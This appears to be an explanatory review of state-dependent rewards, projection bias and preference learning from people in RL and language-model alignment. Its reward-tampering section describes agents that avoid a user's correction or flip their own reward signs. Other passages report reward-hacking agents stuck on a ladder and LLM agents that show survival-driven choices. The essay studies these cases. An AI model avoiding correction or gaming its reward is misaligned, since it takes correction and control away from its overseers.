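The search can take a lot of computation. With four possible moves at each step, there are more than a million sequences of ten moves. On a small grid, a program can avoid most of this work because many sequences pass through the same squares, but larger environments have too many situations to cover. In *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) add that errors in the map tend to accumulate over the course of a plan.

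The map is most useful when the surroundings change too. If someone locks a door, a planner can correct one entry in the map and search again. Successor features are totals computed for the old layout, so new weights don't correct them. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) tested a standard version that received the correct weights, and it still couldn't adapt its stored features to an environment that worked differently. The paper's method can adapt because it also takes a description of how the environment works as input.

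### Stored values depend on past behaviour

The derivation of V = Σ mᵢVᵢ assumes a fixed policy. The reward an agent can expect depends on what it will do, so each Vᵢ is correct only for the policy the agent was following when it learned that value.

Suppose corridor A leads to a room where an animal can take either food or water, each worth 1. Corridor B leads only to water, worth 0.5. The animal has always been hungry, and after some exploration it settled into taking the food whenever it went down A. Leaving out discounting, it has stored these values:

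| | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor A | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor B | 0 | 0.5 |

When the animal becomes thirsty, the weight on food drops to 0 and the weight on water rises to 1. The estimated value is now 0 for corridor A and 0.5 for corridor B, so the animal goes down B and gets half as much water as it could have had from A. The 0 is an accurate record of how much water the animal used to get from A. The successor representation makes the same mistake because it has recorded almost no visits to the water in that room.

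Calculating each value as if the agent will behave in the best way for that kind of reward doesn't help. Corridor A would then be worth 1 for food and 1 for water. An animal that was both hungry and thirsty would add these up to 2, although it can only take one of them. It would choose A over a corridor with 0.7 of each, even though that corridor is worth 1.4 and A is worth only 1. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found the same problem in agents made up of several learners, each with its own reward. Adding the learners' values leads to the best overall behaviour if each learner bases its values on what the whole agent actually does, but not if each assumes the agent will act only to maximise that learner's reward.

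Barreto and colleagues solve this by storing a separate set of values for each of several policies. At every step, the agent uses its new weights to calculate each action's value under each stored policy, then takes the action with the highest value. If the animal had also practised while thirsty, it would have a second set of values in which corridor A is worth 1 for water, and it would choose A.

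Barreto and colleagues proved a limit on how much an agent can lose this way, compared with behaving perfectly:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ d + ε)

Here d is the distance between the new weights and the nearest weights the agent has trained on, φ is the largest size of the features in one step, and ε is the error in the stored values. The guarantee weakens as the new need differs more from the old ones.

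The theorem's limit on loss can be too weak to be useful. Suppose γ is 0.9, φ is 1 and the stored values are exact. An agent has practised pure hunger, with weights of 1 on food and 0 on water, and pure thirst, with the reverse. If both weights are now 0.6, d is 0.72 and the theorem limits the agent's loss to 14.4. But the agent can't collect more than about 8.5 in total, so the limit rules out nothing. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the limit is 2.8 out of a possible 9.1, which is informative.

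In practice, agents can do much better than the theorem guarantees. In one 2020 experiment by Barreto and colleagues, an agent practised collecting coffee and collecting food on a grid. The researchers then gave food a negative weight, so the agent had to collect coffee while avoiding food. It did fairly well immediately, although it had never practised avoiding anything. An ordinary learner starting from scratch did much worse at first but eventually overtook it.

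Networks that take the weights as an input avoid the corridor mistake in another way. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate value for each objective, much as Reward Bases does, but each value also depends on the weights. It has to, because changing the weights changes what the agent will do, and therefore how much of each reward it will get. For example, the corridor agent would need V_water(A) to be 0 when it is hungry and 1 when it is thirsty.

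Animals may have a similar limitation. Menezes and colleagues simulated agents that explored a maze before it contained any reward. Agents that always ended their exploration at the future reward site learned fastest once the reward appeared, because their successor representations already led there. Rats show a similar pattern. People may also reuse old policies, according to *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. To distinguish this from planning, the study compares an agent that considers every possible solution with one that considers only the solutions that were best in training.

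### Needs that don't fit the stored kinds

Reweighting can only produce combinations of the kinds of reward the agent has stored. An agent with values for food and water can compute values for any mixture of hunger and thirst, but not for a salt shortage, because it has no weight for salt.

The shopper's two kinds of reward worked well for hunger and fullness. Suppose she now gets seasick and finds stew and salad equally revolting, at −5 each. The only weights that give this result are −0.38 for filling and −1.54 for freshness. With these weights, dry toast, which has 3 units of filling and no freshness, gets a value of −1.15, but it may be the only thing she wants. To value toast correctly, she would need to have stored how well each food settles the stomach, and she had no reason to do that before she was first seasick.

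Behavioural foundation models learn their features, so the same problem depends on what the model has learned to distinguish. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the policy for a new reward is optimal if that reward is a combination of the learned features. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features can collapse during training, and that performance on new rewards is then poor. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) shows that some performance guarantees still hold for rewards that no combination of the features can reproduce.

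Adding up weighted rewards also can't express every preference, even when the kinds of reward are right. Suppose an animal can have 1 unit of food, 1 unit of water, or 0.4 of each. With equal weights these options are worth 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and with unequal weights one of the first two is worth even more. No positive weights select the mixed option, even if the animal needs a little of both to survive. De las Heras Molins and colleagues mention this limitation, and add that weights can't enforce a strict order of priority. A designer could treat "some of both" as another kind of reward, but would have to think of it in advance.

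### Where the weights come from

An agent that has stored all the right values still needs weights to use them for an internal state it has never been in. It can work out those weights if it can sample rewards in the new state. The shopper needed only two dishes to find her two weights for being seasick, and could then calculate a value for every other food. Behavioural foundation models do the same with more features and samples. Someone has to supply those samples, or the agent has to collect them by acting. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) addresses the second case. Neither option helps an agent that must choose before it enters the new state.

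Innate wiring can supply a weight without any samples. Millidge and colleagues suggest that the brain might set each drive weight in proportion to the difference between the ideal and current levels of something in the body. Salt would have a positive weight when the body has too little and a negative weight when it has too much. A rat with this rule would value salt the first time it ran short. In principle, it could also put tomorrow's expected salt level into the rule and get tomorrow's weight, but a circuit that reads the level directly from the blood might not be able to use an imagined one.

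People can also get weights from what others tell them, as when a sailor tells the shopper to pack dry toast. Artificial agents routinely get weights this way, since a user can type them in. Without such advice, an agent has to rely on a prior, such as the average effect of similar states on itself or on others.

Projection bias can be described as an error in the weights. If we put the weighted sum into Loewenstein and colleagues' formula, the weight a person predicts for each kind of reward is

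(1 − α) mᵢ(s) + α mᵢ(s′)

where s is her future internal state and s′ is her present one. With α at 0.4, the full shopper expects filling to have a weight of 0.6 on Tuesday, when it will really be 1. That makes the stew worth 6.4 and the salad 3.6, the same figures as before. She can know exactly how filling a stew is and still underrate it.

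## How does an agent with state-dependent rewards plan for its own changes?

Millidge and colleagues point out that the formula V = Σ mᵢVᵢ is correct only while the drive weights stay constant. They rarely do in a living animal, which may be full when it sets out for food and hungry when it gets there. When its drives change like this, an agent that weights its stored values by its present drives makes the error that Loewenstein and colleagues call projection bias, in its most extreme form (α = 1).

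### Why present weights amount to complete projection bias

The derivation below comes from neither paper, but it uses only their published equations. Let mᵢ be the weight on reward i now, and let mᵢ′ and mᵢ″ be its weights one and two steps later. The true value multiplies each reward by the weight the agent will have when that reward arrives:

True V(x) = E[ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) + γ Σ mᵢ′rᵢ(x′) + γ² Σ mᵢ″rᵢ(x″) + … ]

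The Reward Bases estimate multiplies all of them by today's weight:

Estimated V(x) = E[ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x) + γ Σ mᵢrᵢ(x′) + γ² Σ mᵢrᵢ(x″) + … ]

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves the error:

Error = E[ γ Σ (mᵢ − mᵢ′) rᵢ(x′) + γ² Σ (mᵢ − mᵢ″) rᵢ(x″) + … ]

The immediate reward drops out of the error, so the estimate is right about food the animal is about to eat. It misjudges each later reward by however much the weight will have changed. The Reward Bases estimate uses only today's weight, which corresponds to an α of 1 in the projection bias formula. With a smaller α, the error is α times as large. People's α is usually between about 0.3 and 0.5, so they make about a third to a half of this agent's error.

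### Packing for a journey

Suppose an agent is leaving on a journey and has room for one unit of food or one unit of water, which it will consume on arrival. It has just eaten, so food has a weight of 0.1 now but will have a weight of 1.0 on arrival. Water has a weight of 0.6 throughout. Discounting reduces the value of both items by the same factor, so we can leave it out.

The agent should pack the food, which will be worth 1.0 against 0.6 for the water. If it uses its present weights, it compares 0.1 with 0.6 and packs the water. An agent with partial projection bias expects the food to be worth

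(1 − α) × 1.0 + α × 0.1 = 1 − 0.9α

The value the traveller expects from the food is below 0.6 when α is above 0.44, and estimates of α in humans fall on both sides of 0.44. With an α of 0.3, the traveller expects the food to be worth 0.73 and packs it, but with an α of 0.5, the traveller expects it to be worth 0.55 and takes the water.

If hunger rises steadily during the journey, the agent that uses present weights will start to prefer food a little over halfway through, when it can no longer change what it packed.

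### Letting the value estimate see the internal state

The usual repair is to treat the internal state as part of the agent's circumstances. The learner stores V(x,s) instead of V(x) and updates it like this:

V(x,s) ← V(x,s) + η[ r(x,s) + γV(x′,s′) − V(x,s) ]

Here s′ is the agent's internal state one step later. The update includes the value of being in the next place with the next level of hunger, so the agent also learns to expect its hunger to grow. The agents in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) work this way. They observe their surroundings and their own internal state, and in one version of the experiment they also observe a partner's internal state.

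The benefit is clearest when the agent's hunger at departure differs from its hunger on arrival. Suppose the agent makes two kinds of trip equally often. In one, it leaves after breakfast and arrives hungry. In the other, it leaves before breakfast, eats on the train and arrives full.

| | Leaves full, arrives hungry | Leaves hungry, arrives full |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on food at departure | 0.1 | 1.0 |
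| Weight on food on arrival | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Right item | Food | Water |
| Agent using present weights packs | Water | Food |
| Agent with one stored value per item packs | Water | Water |
| Agent that stores V(x,s) packs | Food | Water |

The agent that plans with its present weights chooses wrongly every time. An ordinary learner averages the two trips, so it values food at 0.55 and always takes the water. Only the third agent learns to pack food when it is full at the door.

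But the agent learns this from trips it has made. If the railway stops serving meals, the agent will keep packing water when it leaves hungry until enough bad arrivals have corrected its estimates. It also has no basis for choosing in an internal state it has never been in. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, an online essay by the researcher who proposed Reward Bases, argues that this repair therefore can't explain the salt rats.

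The agent must also have experienced changes between internal states, not only the states themselves. A network trained with weights that vary between practice runs but stay fixed within each run learns what each item is worth to an agent whose weights never change. So given weights of 0.1 for food and 0.6 for water, it will pack the water. Shuvaev and colleagues avoided this problem in their four-room experiment by letting the needs grow during each run.

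The other drawback of a table of V(x,s) is its size. For a grid of 36 squares with two kinds of reward, Reward Bases stores 72 numbers, while a table of V(x,s) stores 3,600 if hunger and thirst each have ten levels.

### Rewards that come from keeping a body in balance

Instead of starting from drive weights, Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive rewards directly from the body's needs. Each quantity the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

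D = ( Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵖ )^(1/q)

where hᵢ is the current level of quantity i, hᵢ* is its set point, and p and q are constants that control how steeply the drive rises. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces D.

With one need, and with p at 4 and q at 2, the drive is the square of the gap. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and a meal provides 3 units:

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
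|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a hungry animal but slightly unpleasant to one that is nearly full, because it overshoots what that animal needs. Needs also interfere with each other. If the hungry animal is also 6 units short of water, the meal reduces its drive from 50.9 to 37.1, so the reward is 13.8 instead of the 27 it would be without thirst. Keramati and Gutkin say this matches evidence that one need can suppress interest in another, as when hungry animals lose interest in sex.

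Keramati and Gutkin show that for small outcomes, this reward is roughly the size of the outcome times a number that depends on present need, which is how a drive weight works. The approximation gets worse as the outcome gets larger. For the animal with 9 units of energy, the approximation gives the meal a reward of +6, when the actual reward is −3.

Discounting turns out to be essential. Write D₀ for the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each step. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, for any path that ends at the set point,

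total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can collect more reward only by keeping the later drives low. Maximising reward is then the same goal as staying close to the set point. But if γ is 1, the second term disappears and every such path earns the same reward.

For example, an agent with 4 units of energy might eat 3 units, then 3 more, and then rest. Its drive falls from 36 to 9 to 0 and stays there. Another agent with 4 units lets its energy fall to 2, waits a step, and then eats 8 units, so its drive rises from 36 to 64, stays at 64, and then drops to 0. Without discounting, both earn a total reward of 36, although the second spent two steps closer to starvation. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first earns 35.1 and the second 23.8.

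An agent with state-dependent rewards can learn to act before a need arises. Keramati and Gutkin simulate an experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham (1980), who gave rats a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive signal. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days because the rats learned to warm themselves at the signal. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, warming up at the signal increases total reward because it prevents a larger deviation from normal temperature later.

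Keramati and Gutkin argue that the incentive salience model of Zhang, Berridge and colleagues can't explain this, because it depends only on the body's present condition, and the rat's temperature is still normal when the signal comes. The packing agent has the same problem. The rats did provide for a need they didn't yet have, but they had already experienced that need over several days, much like Brea and colleagues' simulated jay.

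Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their learner has to experience an internal state to learn which actions are good in it, which is a problem if the state is fatal. They answer that the agent gets a warning, since each step away from the set point brings a negative reward. In one simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set point and moved one unit at a time for 1,500 steps. None got more than 61 units away from it. The warning works for dangers that build up gradually, but it wouldn't protect an agent from a poison that has no effect until the dose is lethal.

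### Should an agent protect its present drives?

An agent that can foresee changes in its drives may also be able to influence them. Its reasons to act depend on which weights it uses to score its plans.

Suppose the traveller who leaves full can take a pill before setting out. One pill suppresses appetite, so food still has a weight of 0.1 on arrival. Another causes thirst, which raises the weight on water to 2. The traveller can also swap water for food at the destination.

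If the traveller scores plans by the weights it will have later, its best plan is to take the thirst pill and pack water. The water will then be worth 2.0, but the pill will have made the traveller easier to satisfy without making it better off.

If the traveller scores plans by today's weights, being thirstier on arrival doesn't make the water worth more. But it can foresee that it will arrive hungry and swap its water for food, which by today's weights is a drop from 0.6 to 0.1. Either pill would prevent the swap by making the traveller prefer water when it arrives, so it has a reason to take one. A traveller that uses today's weights and ignores the coming change has no reason to take either pill. It packs water, arrives hungry, and swaps the water for food.

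*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses the same three kinds of agent in a small grid world. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The error is corrected if the agent passes the user. Some tiles also let the agent itself switch the sign of either reward.

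| How the agent scores its plans | Traveller | Rocks and diamonds |
|---|---|---|
| By its later rewards | Takes the thirst pill | Makes both rewards positive and collects everything |
| By its present rewards, foreseeing that its later choices will change | Takes either pill to stop itself swapping | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its present rewards, ignoring the change | Takes no pill and swaps on arrival | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |

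The agent in the last row treats today's rewards as permanent, so it plans as if α were 1. Ignoring future changes makes an agent easy to correct, and Everitt and colleagues recommend such agents where the user's ability to change the reward function matters more than the agent protecting it from accidents. But it also makes an agent bad at providing for itself. If the traveller can't swap, planning this way leaves it hungry with a bottle of water.

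Everitt and colleagues also describe agents that plan for changes without trying to steer them. One kind treats the user's corrections as evidence about a single intended reward function, and goes to the user as soon as it can to learn that function. Another scores its plans by the reward function it would have had after following a fixed, safe routine. A traveller of this second kind would pack food, because food would have a weight of 1.0 after an ordinary journey, and it would gain nothing by taking a pill. The method fits bodily needs imperfectly, because if the traveller eats on the way, its hunger under the routine is still 1.0, and it will go on valuing food as if it hadn't eaten.

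Their proofs also assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it carries no information about what will happen next. Hunger violates both assumptions, because the energy shortage that causes it also weakens the body and predicts collapse. An animal therefore has good reasons to influence its own hunger, mainly by eating, and would die if it followed a rule against doing so.

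Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the fall in drive, which removes an incentive to go hungry before eating. Suppose the reward for a meal were instead its size times the energy gap. A meal of 3 units would earn 18 at a gap of 6. If the agent first let the gap grow to 8, the same meal would earn 24, or 21.6 after one step of discounting, so the agent would gain by waiting. When reward is the fall in drive, letting the gap grow loses at least as much reward as it adds to the meal's reward. However, an agent that could lower its own set point from 10 to 4 would close a gap of 6 without eating.

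People seem to resist their changing appetites surprisingly little. *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL* takes hunger and fullness as proof that an intelligent creature can have its goals changed many times a day and mostly accept it, and suggests building AI systems with similar controls. But it adds that many people would probably remove their own controls if they could, to get pleasure without building up tolerance. People may therefore accept hunger partly because they have no alternative.

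### Recent experiments with changing drives

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, let an agent learn how much weight to give achievement, energy and safety. They first trained a controller to pursue any fixed mixture of the three, then froze it. A second network set the mixture based on the current situation and received a reward of 1 for every step the agent stayed alive. It learned to change priorities as circumstances changed, and it kept the agent alive better than the fixed mixtures or hand-written rules they tested.

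These weights don't have to match present need. The second network can give energy more weight while the battery is still full, if doing so has led to longer survival. The survival reward stays the same, so the agent never has to choose between its present and later weights when scoring a plan. The agent can only select among behaviours the controller has learned. Liu and colleagues prove that its possible loss depends on how well those behaviours can reproduce the best one.

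*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske et al., 2026) studies an agent that can't sense all its needs clearly at once. The agent had to survive 60 steps on a small grid while managing hunger, thirst and a kind of suffocation that built up on water tiles. When it spread its attention evenly, it read each need correctly 65% of the time and survived 20% of its runs. When it focused on whichever need seemed most urgent, it read that need correctly 90% of the time, but the others less accurately, and survived 41% of its runs. An agent with full knowledge of the environment survived about 66%. Focusing on the least urgent need was worse than spreading attention evenly.

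About half of the gain disappeared when the agent used the sharper readings to update its beliefs but not to plan. But the agent planned only three steps ahead, and hunger and thirst grew by one unit per step, so its most urgent need at the start of a plan was usually a good guide to its most urgent need at the end. The packing problem is harder because the ranking of needs reverses.

Researchers can give a language model a level to maintain even though it has no body. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in ten runs of 100 steps per task. At each step the model chose how much to consume, and random changes pushed the level up or down. Consumption earned a small reward, but straying more than 10 units from the target incurred a penalty of ten times the distance. With one level to maintain, both models mostly succeeded.

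With two independent levels, both models sometimes began well and then pushed one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then let the second drift to more than 220 above its target. In another run, it consumed more and more, and at step 99 it added 325 units to one level, leaving it 10,984 above its target. That step brought a reward of 325 for consumption and a penalty of about 110,000, and the model had access to both figures.

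This is a failure to respond to a present need, so we can learn little from it about forecasting later ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest the models may have been copying their own earlier answers. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of whether language-model agents stick to their goals, supports that explanation because it links drift to a growing tendency to match patterns as the record of past steps gets longer. Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report how often the runaway behaviour occurred, and both models date from 2024. Current models handle much longer tasks, so the result may not apply to them.

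Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, gave language-model agents energy that ran down as they moved, and removed any agent that reached zero. They told the agents to fetch treasure but not to survive. GPT-4o went for the treasure in every run when the route was safe, but in only a third of runs when the route crossed lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went for it in every run on both routes. The reported rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs per condition.

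Here too, the agents could see the danger when they chose. The two-trip packing problem would test a language model's foresight more directly, because a model that chose by its hunger at departure would pack the wrong item on both trips.

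## What does a system learn from people who mispredict themselves?

An agent that packs food for its own journey finds out on arrival how good the food was, but an AI system packing for a person can't feel her rewards. It has to infer them from what she chooses, says or rates, which researchers call value learning. If she chooses in one internal state and lives with the result in another, the system learns from her forecasts of her rewards, which projection bias distorts.

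### From choices to a reward model

Developers of language models mostly use comparisons. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Engineers then take many such choices and fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score r. They assume that the chance of picking A over B depends only on the gap between the scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

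The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the option with the higher score. (It is unrelated to the β of present bias.) When β is 1, people have a 50% chance of picking either of two options with equal scores, a 73% chance of picking one that leads by 1, and a 95% chance of picking one that leads by 3. Fitting infers the scores from people's choices, so if they pick A over B 73% of the time, the program adjusts the scores until A leads by 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

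The formula allows only for random mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual assumption that each response has a fixed probability of winning and that disagreement among raters is noise around it. This noise averages out as the data grow.

### Why more answers don't help

Suppose a meal-planning system learns from the shopper, who always plans Tuesday's dinner after lunch. With an α of 0.4, she forecasts 6.4 for the stew and 3.6 for the salad, when they will really be worth 10 and 4. With β at 1 she picks stew 94% of the time, and the system concludes that stew leads by 2.8, when the true lead is 6. Another thousand choices after lunch will only measure the 2.8 more precisely. In general, the learned gap between A and B approaches

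(1 − α)[u(A,s) − u(B,s)] + α[u(A,s′) − u(B,s′)]

where s is her state at dinner and s′ her state when she chooses. This is her own forecast. The system has no appetite, but its estimates now contain her α.

The system still ranks stew first, so the error may do no harm. But if stew takes more effort, which subtracts 4 units from its value, the system will serve salad and leave her 2 units worse off.

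Asking her at different times of day only partly corrects the estimate. If she makes half her choices for hungry evenings while hungry and half while full, the fitted lead is about 3.5. The errors can't cancel, because they are all in the direction of fullness. They could cancel for an intermediate state, such as mild hunger, if she were sometimes hungrier and sometimes fuller than that when choosing.

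Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a similar argument about the moods of paid raters. If a fifth of all judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to favour one kind of response, the overall preference moves from 50% to 53%, however many judgments are collected. That adds 0.12 to the gap in scores. Training can then enlarge the effect, because it multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. With λ at 0.1, the odds more than triple. They worry that raters who spend their days on distressing material come to prefer instant comfort and validation, but they offer no data showing that this has happened.

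### Two answers, too many explanations

A cleverer system might try to detect the bias and correct for it. The snack study shows why this is hard. Suppose the system has only the orders people placed in a mismatched state: 56% junk food from full people ordering for a hungry afternoon, and 42% from hungry people ordering for a time when they would be full. Let H be the true percentage who want junk food when hungry and F the true percentage when full. Then

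56 = (1 − α)H + αF

42 = (1 − α)F + αH

Adding the two lines gives H + F = 98. Subtracting them gives (1 − 2α)(H − F) = 14. There are two equations and three unknowns, so each value of α comes with its own account of what people like:

| Assumed α | Want junk food when hungry | Want junk food when full |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 63% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 84% |
| 1 | 42% | 56% |

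Every row reproduces the 56 and the 42 exactly. A system that assumes perfect foresight infers that hunger makes little difference, while one that assumes an α of 0.4 infers that it changes most people's minds. In the last two rows, people want junk food more when they are full, but mispredict themselves so badly that their orders show the opposite. That is absurd, but the two answers can't rule it out, and neither could a bigger sample of the same answers.

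Answers from people in the matching state make it possible to estimate α. They were 78% when hungry and 26% when full, a difference of 52 points, compared with 14 points between the mismatched groups. So 1 − 2α is 14/52 and α is about 0.37, between the earlier estimates of 0.31 and 0.42, which each used one direction of error. This α predicts 59% and 45% for the mismatched groups, both 3 points too high but well within sampling error. One matching answer would have been enough. With only the 78%, the equations give 20 for F and 0.38 for α.

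### What behaviour leaves open

The table is a small instance of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with her behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Their proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and outputs the behaviour. An observer who acts on one of these reward functions can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

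Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that this measure favours the wrong explanations. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Another is that she wants whatever she does at each moment, so she never makes a mistake. A third, about as simple as the sensible explanation, is that she wants the reverse of everything we think she wants and is as bad as possible at getting it. Their argument that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the first two is mostly qualitative, as they acknowledge, but even without that argument, simplicity would not rule out the third.

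The matching-state answers settle the snack case only if we assume that people who order in the matching state order what they really want. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative, because nobody can derive them from observation alone. This one is plausible but open to challenge, since people took more junk food on the day than they had ordered. To decide whether the order or the snack they took shows what they really want, we need a view about self-control that we can't get from more snack data.

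Armstrong and Mindermann don't think this makes value learning hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some assumptions of this kind, and designers could try to build those in.

### Projection that looks like impatience

A system can also attribute an error to the wrong bias. Suppose a healthy woman can pay now for a treatment that will spare her 10 units of discomfort when she is ill next year. She cares about next year as much as this one, but her α is 0.4, and the treatment would be worth nothing to her in her present health. She will pay at most 6. An analyst who assumes that she forecasts correctly will infer that she cares about next year only 60% as much as this one. If the analyst asks her during an illness instead, she will pay 10 and seem perfectly patient.

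Zhang (2021), in *Times Are Changing*, tested this online with 430 people, who did ten unpleasant tasks in each of two sessions, two days apart. During the first session, they named the wage they would want for one extra task, to be done after a rest, either later that day or two days later. Some answered after one task and others after nine. The tired people wanted more for work on either date, and their tiredness affected the wages more than the delay did. An analyst who ignored the tiredness would have inferred discount factors that differed by up to 44%, depending on when people answered.

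How best to help someone who neglects her health depends on why she does it. If she is impatient, a reward for acting now might help. If she can't imagine being ill, Zhang suggests that programmes to help people visualise the future may work better.

### When anticipation passes for reward

A system can go wrong even with a person who forecasts perfectly. Shopping for stew is a chore with a reward of −1, but it has a value of 7.1 because of the dinner it leads to. If the shopper chooses shopping over an hour on the sofa, that choice reflects shopping's value rather than its reward.

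Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, model people as judging a short stretch of events by the rewards within it plus the value of the situation where it ends, whereas standard reward learning assumes that people count only the rewards. Marklund et al. prove that if people compare single steps from the same starting point, and the comparisons link all the situations together, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals the value plus a constant. A system that learned from the shopper this way would treat standing at the till as worth 7.1 in itself. With longer stretches, it would learn a mixture of reward and value. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that people judge a partial sequence of steps by imagining where it will lead.

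This can be harmful even though it rewards progress, as Marklund and colleagues show with an example that has three situations. An agent begins in a waiting area, where the reward is 0 and attempts to leave rarely succeed. It then reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the goal, which has a large reward but sends it straight back to the waiting area.

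Suppose the goal is worth 100 and each attempt to leave the waiting area succeeds 1% of the time. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of 0.97 per step. But the system has learned a reward of 5 for the stepping stone, because people were pleased whenever the agent got there. Under the learned rewards, moving on earns 1.03 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 5. The agent therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

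The trouble arises when an agent can rarely revisit the goal but can easily repeat a step towards it. Marklund and colleagues give a real case from Ibarz and colleagues (2018), who trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned its rewards from transcripts of good therapy. It might keep having a patient resist a compulsion for one minute and never move on to longer periods, because a cured patient stops coming.

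Their theorems about harm cover only the three-situation example, and they expect learned rewards in practice to be a messier mixture. They also mention a more reassuring result by Knox and colleagues (2024), who considered feedback that measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. Using that shortfall as the reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but agents did poorly in experiments where the learned reward only approximated the shortfall.

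Projection bias makes the confusion between reward and value worse. The full shopper with an α of 0.4 expects the stew to be worth 6.4, so she values the shopping trip at 4.18. A system that takes 4.18 as the reward for being in the shop is wrong, because that reward is −1. Nor is 4.18 the correct value of the trip, which is 7.1.

### Someone who is still finding out what she likes

People also learn their own tastes over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues give the example of a film service user who tries various genres before deciding that she likes thrillers. They ask what an observer can infer from the choices she makes before then, without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

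What a system can learn from a person depends on how she learns what she likes. Suppose we know only that her choices improve, so that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks to zero. The system can then do well at finding her favourite by assuming it is whatever she picked last, but it can't reliably learn how much she likes anything else. Someone who watches only thrillers may like all genres equally or detest the others, and her choices look the same in both cases. The system will need to tell these cases apart when there are no thrillers left to watch.

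A viewer's choices reveal more when they are imperfect. If she picks better films more often but not always, as in the formula for reward models, an observer can infer from the frequencies how much she likes every genre. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error then shrinks towards zero if the viewer's own estimates converge on the truth.

Projection bias may violate that condition, because it persists even for states people know well. If someone's forecasts settle on a blend of their present and future tastes, the observer will very accurately recover that blend rather than their future tastes.

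### Building the bias into the model

One remedy is to give the system a model of how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote programs that simulate people with false beliefs or a weakness for nearby temptations, then searched for the combination of tastes, beliefs and biases that best explained a set of choices. In one example, a person eats at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts, but the paper's model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because passing a doughnut shop on the way could have tempted her. People who were shown similar routes also favoured explanations based on temptation.

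Evans and colleagues didn't include projection bias, but it would be easy to add by replacing true tastes with forecast ones and treating α as another unknown. Unless some of the data came from people in the matching state, though, the system would face the same problem as in the snack table, where many pairs of α and tastes fit equally well.

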